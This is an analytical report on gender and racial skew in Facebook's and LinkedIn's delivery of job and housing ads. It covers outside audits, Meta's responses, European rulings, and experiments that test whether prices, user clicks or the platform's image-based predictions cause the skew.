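A platform could also object that a few test ads do not represent the millions that others buy. Facebook did not raise this in its press statements on the 2019, 2021 and 2024 audits, although the first auditors had acknowledged the limitation. LinkedIn has made a similar argument about ordinary posts in a dispute over whether its feed favours men. In Social Media Today's *Does LinkedIn’s algorithm promote male profiles over female?*, a LinkedIn representative replies that a side-by-side comparison of a user's own posts doesn't automatically imply bias if the posts are not perfectly representative. The same objection to ad audits would depend on whether ads from real employers and landlords skew as much as the auditors' ads do.

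Facebook has fought one group of outside researchers over how to collect data on real ads. In September 2020 New York University's engineering school launched the Ad Observatory, a project on political advertising. More than 6,500 volunteers had signed up by October to use a browser extension that recorded the political ads Facebook showed them, according to Fox Business' *Facebook seeks shutdown of NYU research into political ad targeting* (2020). Unlike a paired audit, the extension could observe ads that the researchers had not bought, but the volunteers were not a random sample of users.

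Facebook told the researchers that the project broke its ban on bulk data collection, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts. Mike Clark, a product management director at the company, set out its reasons:

- The extension evaded Facebook's detection systems and collected usernames, links to profiles and the explanations that users receive of why they are seeing an ad. Some of this information was not public.
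- It also gathered data about people who had neither installed it nor agreed to the collection.
- Facebook had warned the researchers in the summer of 2020, before the launch, and in October gave them 45 days to stop.
- It had offered them targeting data on ads from the 2020 US elections through its own research platform, and they had declined.

Clark (2021), in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*, also linked the decision to the company's privacy programme under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Facebook had reason to be cautious, because in 2019 it had agreed to pay $5 billion to settle FTC claims that it shared people's data without their consent. Relman Colfax notes that the settlement also requires Facebook to report any incident in which a third party has probably improperly obtained or used the personal information of 500 or more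 users.

The researchers disputed the privacy argument. Damon McCoy, a team member, said the "users" whose data Facebook was defending were advertisers who had already agreed to make their ads public, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The Verge Today quotes his colleague Laura Edelson as saying they would stop only if Facebook did the work itself. Tech Policy Press' *Facebook, NYU, and the “risks” of public interest research* concedes that the extension increased Facebook's risk under the FTC order. It argues that every other outside use of Facebook data does too, and that approved businesses could access the company's data interfaces while academics could not.

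Two facts would largely resolve this dispute: whether the extension captured private information about anyone other than volunteers and advertisers, and whether researchers could have answered the same questions with the data Facebook offered. Clark describes that data as more comprehensive, but researchers who use a company's own dataset have to take the company's word that it is complete.

Paired-ad auditors largely avoid this problem because they buy ads and read the same reports as any other customer. Researchers who use fake accounts have some protection in US law. The digital rights group EFF cites a ruling, *Sandvig v. Barr*, that the federal anti-hacking law did not bar researchers from creating tester accounts to study algorithmic discrimination. A platform can still close such accounts for breaking its rules.

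### From reviewing delivery to correcting it

Facebook's tone changed soon after the "no evidence" remark. In an April 2019 reply to Ali and colleagues, the company called its targeting changes "only a first step" and said it had been looking at its delivery system and was "exploring more changes". It did not dispute the findings in that reply, though it asked the researchers to label their race figures as estimates.

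Facebook hired Laura Murphy, a former ACLU executive, in May 2018 to lead a civil rights audit, and its recommendations were not binding, according to the Los Angeles Times (2020). According to the audit, by July 2020 Facebook had made specific commitments on ad targeting but none on delivery, where it had promised only to study algorithmic bias with outside experts. It had since held workshops and round tables, but the auditors wrote that these did not match the urgency that civil rights groups felt, and that the groups feared harm "in the interim".

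Facebook gave the auditors two reasons for moving slowly. Most methods of measuring bias require a company to collect or estimate sensitive facts about people, such as race, and Facebook was unsure who should decide whether a social network may do that. Experts also disagreed about which measure of fairness to use, and some measures conflict. The auditors accepted that these questions were difficult but replied that Facebook could not wait for a consensus that might never come.

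The auditors also described Fairness Flow, a tool that Facebook's teams could use to check whether a model's predictions were equally accurate for different groups. Its use was voluntary, and teams had applied it only a few times. Facebook's two examples of its early fairness work concerned a video-calling camera and the moderation of political content in India, not ads. The auditors could not say whether such pilots worked, partly because they lacked full access to the details.

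In 2021 Facebook said it had "teams working on ads fairness today". MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021) reported that the company had previously declined to discuss the details because of litigation, and that its ads team had blamed technical challenges for the limited progress. Korolova saw no noticeable change in delivery since 2019. Piotr Sapiezynski, a co-author of the 2019 audit, rejected the technical explanation, saying Facebook could meanwhile switch off optimisation for housing, job and credit ads, an option the 2019 audit had raised. He said the company had yet to acknowledge a problem.

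In its 2022 settlement with the Justice Department, Meta agreed to correct the delivery of housing ads, which it does through its Variance Reduction System. Korolova told The Intercept that Meta extended its efforts to job and credit ads voluntarily, "perhaps to preempt lawsuits". By building the system, Meta accepted in practice that an ad's actual audience can differ from its eligible audience and that the platform can reduce the difference, but not necessarily that the difference was unlawful.

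In June 2024, after an audit reported that Facebook steered for-profit colleges' ads towards Black users, Meta's spokesperson Daniel Roberts called fairness in ads "an industry-wide challenge" and said Meta was "actively building technology designed to make additional progress in this area". He neither accepted nor disputed the result in his statement. Korolova replied that Meta had not engaged with the auditors directly and did not seem to have extended its corrections beyond housing, jobs and credit. The 2021 result for LinkedIn is one reason to doubt that fairness is equally hard for the whole industry.

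### The European findings

Two European equality bodies have since obliged Meta to be more specific, after taking up complaints based on test job ads that the campaign group Global Witness had bought. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary, which manages its ads in Europe, had failed to show that its algorithm does not discriminate by gender. According to a CNN report carried by the Texas station KVIA, the Institute said Meta Ireland had acknowledged that gender "can be part of the algorithm" and had not refuted that this could promote stereotyping. Meta declined to comment to CNN.

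In Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (October 2026), Berty Bannor, a lawyer for one of the groups that complained, said Meta accepted at the hearing that the algorithm uses age, interests, location and gender to decide who sees which ad. This is an opponent's account of Meta's position, but the Institute's own words support it on gender. The Turkish news agency also reports that the Institute did not find age discrimination, and that Meta denied throughout that the Netherlands had jurisdiction over it.

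France's Defender of Rights ruled on 10 October 2025 that Meta's system amounted to indirect sex discrimination and gave the company three months to report what it would do about its job ads. "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options," a Meta spokesperson said, according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*.

Meta has acknowledged that gender can be an input to ad delivery in Europe, but not that the resulting audiences are discriminatory. That acknowledgement does not establish how much weight the software gives to gender, or whether job ads would reach a different audience if Meta removed it.

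## Whether prices, clicks or the platform's predictions cause the skew

A job ad can reach more men than women even when the advertiser targets both equally. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) gives three main reasons for this kind of skew: competition between advertisers, which makes some groups more expensive to reach; differences in how often groups engage with ads; and the platform's own predictions of who will find an ad relevant. The cause matters because Facebook can attribute a skew from prices to what other advertisers are willing to pay, and a skew from clicks to its users' behavior. It will find it harder to attribute the skew to anyone else if it comes from predictions that Facebook's software makes before anyone has seen the ad.

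### When women cost more to reach

The evidence for the price explanation comes mostly from one ad for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). For *Algorithmic Bias*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) worked with a small careers website to run it on Facebook in 191 countries. The ad carried the words "Information about STEM careers" and a picture representing the different fields. They targeted men and women over 18 and at first offered up to 20 cents per click in every country. In 29 countries, most of them wealthy, the ad had not reached 5,000 people after a week, so the website raised its offer there to as much as 60 cents.

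Facebook showed the ad about 2.5 million times to men and 2.0 million times to women. The gap was proportionally widest among people aged 35 to 44, where men received 45% more impressions than women. Yet women who saw the ad were more likely to click on it (0.167%, against 0.131% for men).

Lambrecht and Tucker checked several other explanations. Women were not scarce on Facebook, since they made up 54% of its US users and were more active than men. The software also did not seem to be copying local attitudes, because the gap in the number of people reached was no smaller in countries that scored above the median for women's employment, schooling or legal equality. When they counted impressions instead, the gap varied with two of these measures. It was larger where more women worked and smaller where more women had a secondary education. These country comparisons are a weak test of whether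 the software had learned a prejudice, because a model trained on users worldwide could apply the same pattern in every country.

The evidence on prices comes from the bids that Facebook recommended to advertisers, which anyone could look up by age and sex in 2016. The typical recommendation was 45 cents, and Facebook recommended bidding about 5 cents more on average for women than for men. The premium was largest for women aged 25 to 44, roughly the group most likely to miss the STEM ad. The match is not exact, because men aged 45 to 54 received 37% more impressions than women of the same age, even though the premium for those women was small and not statistically significant.

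Advertisers may pay more to reach women partly because women control much of household spending. Lambrecht and Tucker examined an online retailer's records and found that women who clicked on an ad were more likely than men who did so to put something in their shopping cart. In Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, Tucker says that "female eyeballs are more expensive" and that the problem would affect ads for anything from housing to shoes.

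The prices the website paid do not show this. A click from a man cost 12.086 cents on average and a click from a woman 12.087 cents. Lambrecht and Tucker reply that the website set the same maximum bid for both sexes, and that its bills leave out the auctions it lost. If rivals outbid it for the women who were most expensive to reach, it would still have paid ordinary prices to reach the others. That is plausible, but the theory can't be confirmed or refuted from the bills. Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence about rival bids "suggestive rather than conclusive".

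The click rates are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they cover only the people who received the ad. If competition for women was strong, the ad would have won auctions mainly for women the software predicted were unusually likely to click. The women who saw it would then have been more likely to click than the average woman in the audience. A high click rate among them therefore fits the price explanation, but it does not rule out that women as a whole were less likely to click than men.

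Lambrecht and Tucker ran similar campaigns in the United States on three other platforms, and men received more impressions on all of them.

| Platform | Women's share of impressions | Click rate, women and men | Cost per click, women and men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 44% | 0.167% and 0.131% | 12 cents and 12 cents |
| Google's display network | 41% | 1.71% and 0.97% | 20 cents and 19 cents |
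| Instagram | 14% | 0.27% and 0.59% | $1.74 and $0.95 |
| Twitter | 44% | not available | not available |

The shares leave out people whose gender the platform did not know. Instagram had by far the largest gap, but men there clicked more than twice as often as women, so its software may have shown the ad to more men for that reason. On Twitter, the campaign spent about 59 cents per thousand impressions on women and 71 cents on men, the opposite of what the price explanation predicts. But Twitter charged only when someone engaged with the ad, so the lower figure for women may only mean that they engaged less often. The four campaigns show that a gender-neutral ad often reaches more men, but they do not show that prices are always the reason.

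Other studies have found similar gaps. In *STEM and teens*, Cecere, Jean and colleagues (2019) ran 101 simultaneous social media campaigns, one for each high school. Girls received on average 24 fewer impressions than boys, although girls aged 18 and 19 were more likely to click on the ad when they saw it. Corpus and Koenecke studied a US state agency's Google ads for a website that helps people start businesses, and found that the ads went disproportionately to users whom Google had labelled male.

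### What a larger budget buys

Ali and colleagues tested the price explanation by varying only an ad's budget. They ran several copies of the same ad at each daily budget of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50. They did this twice, once targeting audiences built from random phone numbers and once targeting all adult users in the United States. The people shown the ads were over 55% male at the lowest budgets and under 45% male at the highest.

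The share of men fell fairly steadily as the budget rose. The correlation was −0.88 for the ads open to all US users and −0.73 for the others (−1 would be a perfect straight-line decline). Every copy had the same picture and words, so the ad's content cannot explain the change.

The most likely reason is that Facebook tries to make a budget last, so it places low bids for an advertiser with only a dollar to spend. Low bids mostly win users whom few other advertisers want, and more of those users are men. The team could not see individual bids or prices, so this is an inference. But they designed the experiment to test Lambrecht and Tucker's hypothesis, and the result was in the direction it predicted. The result also means that a small employer with little to spend may reach fewer women than a large one running the same ad, even if neither intends to.

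### What equal budgets leave in place

Ali and colleagues removed this cause from their later experiments by running both ads at the same time with the same budget, so that rival bidders affected both alike. Prices could still matter if Facebook rated one ad higher than the other for everyone. Suppose an audience contains 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The best rival ad has a total value of 2 cents for each man and for 500 of the women, and 4 cents for the other 500 women. The software rates ad B above ad A, perhaps because B's picture is sharper, but rates each ad the same for both sexes.

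| | Ad A | Ad B |
|---|---|---|
| Total value for every user | 3 cents | 5 cents |
| Men who see the ad | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Women who see the ad | 500 | 1,000 |
| Women's share of the audience | 33% | 50% |

The two audiences differ by 17 percentage points even though the software did not distinguish between men and women. In practice, Facebook's automatic bidding would probably shrink the difference by lowering bids for an ad that was spending its budget too quickly.

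The budget test gives a rough idea of how large this effect could be. Multiplying the budget by 50 changed the share of men by somewhat more than 10 points. Prices combined with a general difference in quality could therefore cause a skew of a few points between two ads, but they are a poor explanation for gaps of 50 points or more, such as those between some of the 2019 job ads. The budget test measured only gender, so it can't be used to estimate the effect on skew by race.

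### Swapping the pictures

Users' clicks might cause gaps that large. If more men than women click on an ad in its first few minutes, software that learns from clicks may start showing it to more men. To test this, Ali and colleagues made one ad about bodybuilding and another about cosmetics, subjects they expected to appeal mainly to one sex. They ran each with the same budget to an audience selected without regard to gender.

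The researchers first reduced each ad to a link and a blank white image. The audience was 48% male for the bodybuilding ad and 40% male for the cosmetics ad. Adding the text and headline made little difference, but adding the pictures took the bodybuilding ad's audience to 91% male and the cosmetics ad's to 5%. Elsewhere the paper gives lower figures for the bodybuilding ad, such as "over 75%" on average, but the gap between the two ads is very large with any of these figures.

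The text still had some effect. When the team swapped the pictures on the bodybuilding and cosmetics ads, the skew was weaker than when picture and text matched. The ad with the bodybuilding picture and cosmetics text came closest to an even split.

The skew appeared so early that it is hard to explain by learning from clicks. The team collected Facebook's delivery figures every two minutes and found the skew from the beginning. If the software had relied only on reactions to these ads, the two audiences would have started out alike and diverged as the clicks came in.

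The team then let the matching versions run for 6 hours and 32 minutes before swapping their images. Within an hour, the proportions of men and women had reversed. By then the software had more than six hours of reactions to the original ads, all of which would have favoured keeping the old audiences. The team found no significant change in men's or women's click rates after the swap, so people's behaviour did not change enough to explain the reversal.

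This is good evidence against slow learning from clicks, but it does not rule out every kind of feedback. An ad with a budget of $20 a day gets few clicks in an hour, so the team could easily have missed a modest change in click rates. The team also compared only clicks, and people can react to an ad in other ways, such as hiding it or pausing over it.

### Pictures that people could not see

Ali and colleagues suspected that Facebook's software was analysing the pictures and predicting from them who would be interested. To separate this from users' reactions, they took ten photographs, five likely to interest men and five likely to interest women, and made a copy of each that was 98% transparent. The copies look blank to people on a white background, but software can still read the images. They ran the originals, the copies and five plain white images as 25 simultaneous ads with the same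 headline, text and link.

When the team chose Traffic as the ad's objective, Facebook increased the contrast of the transparent pictures until people could see them. With Reach, which asks Facebook to show the ad to as many people as possible, it placed the pictures on a white background without otherwise changing them. The team then targeted the ads at themselves and confirmed that both the mobile app and the desktop site displayed a white square.

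The ads were still skewed. In the audiences built from phone numbers, men made up just over 43% of the people who saw the pictures meant for men, and 39% of those who saw the pictures meant for women. When the team opened the ads to all US adults, the shares were about 60% and 45%. In this second test, the difference between the two sets of transparent pictures had a Z-score over 10, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

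People who received the transparent ads all saw a white square with the same words and link, so they had no reason to react differently to one ad than to another. The difference in delivery must therefore have come from how Facebook's systems processed the image files. The team also detected no difference between the audiences for the visible and transparent versions of the same photographs, so letting people see the pictures had no measurable effect on who received the ads in this experiment.

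The experiment shows that software used the content of the images, but not how. The team acknowledge that the system may have read the hidden image data, or worked from the nearly white version if enough faint detail remained. They also could not tell whether it identified an object such as a barbell, detected a resemblance to earlier ads, or predicted more broadly who would be interested.

The gap was also much smaller than in the first experiment, at most about 15 points for the transparent pictures compared with 86 for the complete bodybuilding and cosmetics ads. Those earlier ads differed from each other in their words and links as well as their pictures, and they ran with the Traffic objective, which seeks clicks. User reactions may have added to their skew once they were running. The results with transparent pictures prove that automated predictions can skew an audience by themselves,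 but not that these predictions cause all the skew in an ordinary ad.

The team did not repeat the test with job or housing ads. They ran those ads at the same time with equal budgets, so prices are unlikely to be the main cause of the skew, but they did not separate the effect of the software's predictions from that of users' reactions. The same software presumably analyses pictures of lumber yards and gyms, but this is an inference from one kind of ad to another.

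### The people in the picture

Many job ads show a worker, and the employer chooses who that is. The 2019 study showed the same mix of people for every job and could not settle whether the race or sex of the people pictured affected delivery. Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues made this the main question of *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization* (2022). They advertised a career guide with ads that differed only in the face shown, using 100 stock photographs divided evenly by sex, race (Black or white) and five age groups from children to the elderly. Their audience had equal numbers of Black and white voters, one group from Florida and the other from North Carolina, and they ran every ad twice, swapping the groups' states the second time.

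Ads with Black faces reached an audience that was 73.8% Black, compared with 56.3% for ads with white faces. Overall, pictures of women did not reach more women than pictures of men did. Pictures of teenage girls reached an audience that was 57% male, and men over 55 received a disproportionate share of the ads showing younger women. Pictures of children reached an audience that was 59% female.

Stock photographs differ in clothing, lighting and expression, and the software might have responded to any of these. Kaplan and colleagues therefore generated five artificial faces with a neural network and altered their apparent age, sex and race while trying to keep everything else the same. Among users under 45, an artificial Black face raised the Black share of the audience by 23 percentage points compared with a white one. Stock photographs had raised it by 25 points in a similar audience. The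 similar results suggest that the software was responding to the face more than to the clothes or background. The control was imperfect because changing a face from male to female also tended to widen its smile.

They then placed the artificial faces on workplace backgrounds and advertised the same eleven kinds of job as the 2019 study. A Black face still raised the Black share of the audience, by about 14 percentage points for women's faces and 7 for men's. The audience for a lumber job ad was 55% Black when the ad showed a Black man and 28% Black when it showed a white man. The sex of the face had no significant effect on the share of women in the audience, so an employer cannot count on a picture of a woman to reach more women.

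The software might have been responding to income differences between Black and white users rather than to race. In a further test, Kaplan and colleagues partly controlled for this by using the poverty rate in each person's ZIP code, and found similar trends.

Kaplan and colleagues' evidence isolates the effect of the face on delivery, but it does not show whether the platform predicted users' responses from the face or reacted to their clicks. The figures cover 24 hours of delivery with the Traffic objective, so if Black users clicked more often on ads showing Black people, the software could have adjusted during the day. The transparent-picture experiment makes it plausible that the software responded to the faces directly, but Kaplan and colleagues did not run a transparent version of their own ads.

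### What employers choose to show

If the face in an ad affects who sees it, employers can influence their audience without using targeting options. Rao and Korolova examined how often employers might be doing this in *Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook* (2023). In January 2023 they collected images from Facebook's public ad library for truck driving, where about 92% of US workers were men, and nursing, where about 88% were women. Of the 159 truck-driver advertisers whose ads showed people, 57% showed only men. Of the 259 nursing advertisers, 42% showed only women.

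Rao and Korolova call this discrimination through image selection, but many of the advertisers used very few pictures. If an employer's only photograph is of one driver, its ads will show only one sex. Among advertisers with at least 15 different images, only 4 of 29 trucking firms showed nothing but men, and only 1 of 19 nursing advertisers showed nothing but women. These advertisers still favoured the stereotype. In a selection of them, 83% of the trucking firms' pictures of people showed men, and 71% of the nursing advertisers' showed women. Both figures are lower than the actual shares of men among truck drivers and women among nurses, so they are weak evidence that the employers meant to discourage anyone.

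The pattern also differed in other kinds of work. Rao and Korolova looked at 15 large advertisers, including delivery firms, shops and the New York police. Ten pictured a larger share of women than worked in the occupation, and four pictured a smaller share. Twelve pictured a clearly smaller share of white people, and none pictured a clearly larger share.

The ad library does not disclose who received these ads, so Rao and Korolova estimated the consequences with Kaplan and colleagues' results for lumber work. They imagined an employer who runs 100 such ads, 51 picturing a white man and 49 a Black man. The first kind reaches an audience that is 72% white and the second one that is 45% white. Together, if each ad reaches the same number of people, the audience is:

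0.51 × 72% + 0.49 × 45% = 58.8% white

They conclude that a difference of 2 points in the pictures becomes a difference of about 17.5 points in the audience, which was 58.8% white and 41.2% not. But an employer who divided the pictures evenly would have reached an audience that was 58.5% white, so the extra white face added only about 0.3 points. Almost all of the gap would exist anyway, because of the job advertised, users' activity or competition from other advertisers. The choice of pictures matters much more when it is one-sided. An employer who used only white men would reach an audience that was 72% white, 13.5 points more than with an even mix.

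Some of the skew in real job ads therefore begins with the employer's choice of which face to show. That choice affects who receives the ad only because Facebook's system delivers ads differently depending on the face pictured.

### Clicks on earlier ads

The experiments directly support two of the three possible causes. Prices affect the share of women who see an ad when budgets differ, and predictions based on the ad's content affect it when budgets are equal. The skew can start without any reactions to the ad itself, though reactions may increase it later.

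The predictions could still come from users' behaviour. Software that sends a nearly invisible photograph to more men must have learned from some source that men are likelier to respond to such pictures. The obvious source is the record of responses to earlier ads, which Meta says it uses to train its current recommendation model. The Intercept gives this as a possible reason for the skew in the 2021 ads for delivery drivers, since men may have clicked on past Domino's ads more often than women. The image experiments cannot test this, because they rule out only the effect of clicks on the test ads, not the effect of many years of clicks on other advertisers' ads.

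Predictions and prices are also harder to separate than the experiments suggest. Five of the six researchers behind the 2019 study published an audit of political ads in 2021, *Ad delivery algorithms: The hidden arbiters of political messaging*. Kaplan and colleagues cite it as evidence that ad delivery can lead to price discrimination and echo chambers. If a campaign has to pay more to reach voters predicted to be a poor match, the higher price is partly due to the platform's prediction, not only to what rivals are willing to pay.

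Publishing the software's code might not show what causes the skew. Lambrecht and Tucker argue that regulators who inspected the code behind their STEM ad would probably have found only an instruction to keep advertisers' costs down, and no sign that fewer women would see the ad. The code might not reveal the effect of predictions learned from past behaviour either. To trace that effect, an investigator would need the records that Facebook used to train its models, and the ability to change them and see whether the audience for a job ad changed too.

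## Whether job qualifications explain the skew

Software that sends a lumber ad mostly to men may be predicting who can do the job. Suppose an audience has 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the job requires a chainsaw certificate that 90 of the men and 10 of the women hold. If the system showed the ad only to certificate holders, 90% of the people who saw it would be men, even if the system didn't use data on anyone's sex. A woman with the certificate would be as likely to see the ad as a man with one.

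US employment law leaves some room for the argument that qualifications explain the skew, through its exception for "bona fide occupational qualifications". Imana and colleagues, in their 2021 audit, expected platforms to rely on this exception, but it allows an ad to ask for one sex only when sex is itself the qualification, as when a film company casts an actress. Facebook would more naturally argue that it selected people on skill, and that more men in the audience had the skill. According to MIT Technology Review, a skew in job ads is justifiable if it comes from legitimate differences in qualifications, whereas housing law allows no such excuse.

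### The same job at two employers

Outside auditors can't read users' profiles, so Imana and colleagues could not sort their audience into qualified and unqualified people. Instead they advertised the same kind of job at two employers. If two lumber firms required the same certificate, 90% of the certificate holders in the audience were men, and the platform selected on nothing else, both ads would reach audiences that were 90% male, with no skew between them. If one ad reached 90% men and the other 70%, the certificate could not explain the difference.

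The paired-ad method relies on three nested groups. *A* is the audience the advertiser targets, *Q* is the people in *A* whom the platform's software considers qualified, and *O* is the people in *Q* who are online while the ads run. *A* is the same for both ads because they target the same list, *Q* should be the same because the jobs have similar requirements, and *O* is the same because the ads run together. The method doesn't require anyone to be qualified, as long as people are equally qualified, or equally unqualified, for both jobs.

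In each pair, one employer's staff, or its industry's, also had to include a much larger share of men than the other's. Imana and colleagues call such an existing imbalance a de facto skew. This let them predict the direction of any skew in ad delivery before buying the ads.

### Three pairs and the evidence behind them

| Job | Employer expected to reach more men | Employer expected to reach more women | Where the jobs were |
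|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% of drivers are men) | Instacart (more than half of drivers are women) | North Carolina |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (women are 19% of all staff) | Netflix (women are 35% of technical staff) | San Francisco area |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (women are 17.9% of the workforce in car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (women are 62% of the workforce in jewellery shops) | North Carolina |

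The evidence for these imbalances is uneven. The figure for Domino's comes from a 2018 gender pay report on company-run stores in Britain, so it does not directly describe drivers in North Carolina. The Instacart figure comes from a 2019 NPR story about suburban mothers who deliver groceries. For the engineers, the team used the companies' own diversity reports, although Nvidia's covered all its employees. According to third-party data, women held as little as 14% of Nvidia's technical jobs.

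The team had no figures for the sales jobs at Leith or Reeds, so they used national data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. They described these figures as shares of sales associates, but the table they cite classifies workers by industry, so the dealership figure probably includes mechanics as well as salespeople.

These weaknesses affect the interpretation more than the measurement. If Domino's drivers in North Carolina were only 80% male, the predicted skew would still be in the same direction. But if the two sales forces were alike, a skew between their ads would still need explaining, though it would no longer be evidence that Facebook was reproducing an imbalance in the workplace.

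### Nine trials on each platform

The team ran all the ads in February 2021. They drew six audiences from North Carolina's voter records, each with about 790,000 to 955,000 people and roughly equal numbers of men and women. They tested each pair of ads on three audiences on Facebook and three on LinkedIn, for nine trials per platform. LinkedIn matched about 12% of the names to accounts, leaving roughly 100,000 people in each audience. Unlike Facebook, LinkedIn did not report the gender of the people it reached, so the team inferred it from location. They could do this because they had taken the men from one half of the state's counties and the women from the other.

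Each ad had a $50 budget and ran for a full day or until the budget was spent. The ads linked to real vacancies and pictured a company logo or office instead of a worker. For these trials the team chose a conversion objective, which directs ads to people likely to take an action such as applying. On both platforms they also set bidding to automatically maximize clicks.

Facebook's delivery was significantly skewed in all nine trials. The Domino's ad reached a larger share of men than the Instacart ad, and the Netflix ad reached a larger share of women than the Nvidia ad. As MIT Technology Review also reported, the car sales ad skewed male and the jewellery ad female. Each skew was in the direction the team had predicted.

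In the sales trials, Facebook's Z-scores were 11 or more, far above the threshold of 1.96. If each ad had 3,000 impressions and women made up about half of the combined audience, a Z of 11 would mean that the share of women differed by about 14 percentage points between the two ads. Repeat impressions are unlikely to explain scores this high. If everyone had seen the ad four times, the true sample would be a quarter as large and Z would fall by half, to 5.5, which is still above the threshold.

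One flaw in the comparison between platforms is that the ads were not always worded alike. The team gave all the LinkedIn ads generic headlines, but took the Facebook text for drivers and sales staff from the real job descriptions. One ad invited people to "Become a driver at Domino's and deliver pizza". Those words might appeal differently to men and women, or lead the software to predict that they would. To check this, the team also ran the Facebook engineering ads with generic headlines and found similar results, but they did not report the same check for the driver and sales ads.

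### What the LinkedIn trials could have missed

LinkedIn's delivery showed no significant skew in eight of its nine trials. DW's *Study unveils gender bias in Facebook job ads* reported that LinkedIn showed the Domino's ad to "nearly the same proportion of women" as the Instacart ad. The counts Imana and colleagues published for one audience show a somewhat larger difference.

Leaving out people whose location LinkedIn did not report, the Domino's ad had 474 impressions, 233 of them to women, and the Instacart ad had 426, with 232 to women. The shares are 49.2% and 54.5%, a gap of 5.3 points in the predicted direction. Women received 465 of the 900 impressions in total, so the combined share is 0.517, and the test gives:

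Z = (0.545 − 0.492) / √[0.517 × 0.483 × (1/426 + 1/474)] = 0.053 / 0.033 ≈ 1.6

This falls short of 1.96, so the trial counts as finding no skew. But the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −1 to +12 points, so the data are compatible with no difference or with quite a large one. If the true gap were 5.3 points, a trial of this size would detect it only a little more than a third of the time. With 3,000 impressions per ad, the same two percentages would give a Z of about 4.1. Many of the study's samples had several thousand impressions, so a gap that was not significant in this LinkedIn trial would have been strong evidence of skew in one of those.

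The null result looks stronger when all three pairs from this audience are considered together:

| Pair | Women's share, first employer | Women's share, second employer | Gap in the predicted direction | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino's and Instacart | 49.2% | 54.5% | +5.3 points | 1.6 |
| Nvidia and Netflix | 52.7% | 53.1% | +0.5 points | 0.1 |
| Leith and Reeds | 52.5% | 46.4% | −6.1 points | −1.6 |

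The gaps average almost zero, with a margin of error of about 4 points. LinkedIn's software did not consistently copy the imbalances between employers in this audience. It might still have skewed the driver ads a little, since averaging would hide a skew that affected drivers and not salespeople.

The exception among the nine trials was a test of the sales ads, with a Z just above the threshold. Imana and colleagues write that the skew was the opposite of what they expected, but they then describe it as "more women for the Reeds ad", which is what they had predicted. In the audience shown above, the sales ads leaned towards more women for Leith. The two sales trials therefore either disagreed with each other or both went against the prediction, unlike the consistent skew on Facebook.

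A single significant result is also unsurprising, because nine independent tests would have a 37% chance of producing at least one even if there were no skew. A Bonferroni correction for nine tests would raise the threshold to about 2.8, which is above the highest Z in the LinkedIn sales trials (2.15).

In their 2025 paper on inferred demographics, Imana and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions about delivery, that errors in assigning people to groups make a real skew look smaller but don't create one where none exists. The LinkedIn figures depend on inferred gender and the Facebook figures do not, so these errors could only have made LinkedIn's delivery look less skewed relative to Facebook's.

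### When the advertiser asks only for reach

Facebook could accept that qualifications don't explain the skew and still hold the employer responsible, because an employer who chooses the conversion objective is asking for people likely to respond.

To test this, the team ran the same three pairs on Facebook with the Reach objective, again with three audiences per pair. The skew was significant in seven of the nine trials: all three for the engineers, and two of three each for the drivers and the sales staff. For every job, the gap was smaller than with the conversion objective.

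Only this second set of ads was placed solely to reach as many people as possible, though The Intercept described all the study's ads that way. So only the reach trials can support Korolova's argument that Facebook may be overruling advertisers who want a broad audience.

The comparison suggests a way to divide responsibility between the employer and the platform. Suppose the gap between two driver ads is 14 points with the conversion objective and 8 points with reach. The employer's request for conversions might explain the extra 6 points, but not the 8 that remain when the employer asks only for a large audience. Imana and colleagues conclude that the platform is responsible for any discrimination under the reach objective.

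The researchers think Facebook bears some responsibility for the other 6 points too. The employer chooses the objective from a menu, but Facebook decides what the software does to achieve it and which data it uses. The team had also declared that their ads were for jobs, so Facebook knew that anti-discrimination law might apply. They suggest that platforms may have to prevent the skew that such objectives cause, or stop offering them for job ads. Without these objectives, an employer with a small budget might receive fewer applications.

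The evidence that the reach objective reduces skew is weaker than the evidence that skew remains under it. The team ran the two objectives at different times and on different audiences, so outside conditions may have affected the size of the gap. They say only that the degree of skew "may be reduced". The two trials without significant skew do not show that the reach objective sometimes removes it, because a smaller gap is harder to detect.

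A smaller gap is also easier to attribute to prices. If Facebook rates one ad higher than the other for everyone, prices can make the two audiences differ by a few percentage points. Prices are a poor explanation for the conversion results, because a general difference in ad quality would be unlikely to produce skews that match the make-up of the employers' staff in three kinds of job.

### Whether the paired jobs are really alike

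The team had no data on the qualifications of the people in their audiences. They say that without it they could not directly test equality of opportunity, meaning whether a qualified woman is as likely to see a job ad as an equally qualified man. Their control for qualifications therefore depends on the two jobs in each pair having the same requirements.

The delivery-driver ads are the most convincing pair because both jobs require someone who can drive and carry an order to a door. Piotr Sapiezynski, a co-author of the 2019 audit but not of this one, told MIT Technology Review that the differences between delivering pizza and delivering groceries are negligible. He accepted that some people could argue that selling cars and selling jewellery require different qualifications.

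A car salesperson may need to explain engines and financing, and a jeweller's assistant may need to know about stones and settings. If more men in North Carolina have sold cars and more women have sold jewellery, a system that selected for relevant experience would skew delivery in the direction Imana and colleagues observed. But both employers might train newcomers, which would make experience an advantage but not a requirement. They do not compare the two vacancies in enough detail to settle this.

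The software engineering ads are an intermediate case. Nvidia designs chips and Netflix runs a streaming service, so their software engineering jobs may require different specialities. If women are scarcer among engineers who write software for hardware, the difference between the ads' audiences could partly reflect who was qualified. But few people on a general list of North Carolina voters were qualified for either job, so Facebook was probably showing both ads mainly to people who were not software engineers.

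The audit's use of clicks as the ads' objective also weakens the qualification defence. People can click on a job ad without being qualified for the job, so software that is good at finding clicks will find qualified people only to the extent that they are the ones who click. Facebook would have to show that its predictions followed people's ability to do the job, but its public response to the audit referred to their interests instead.

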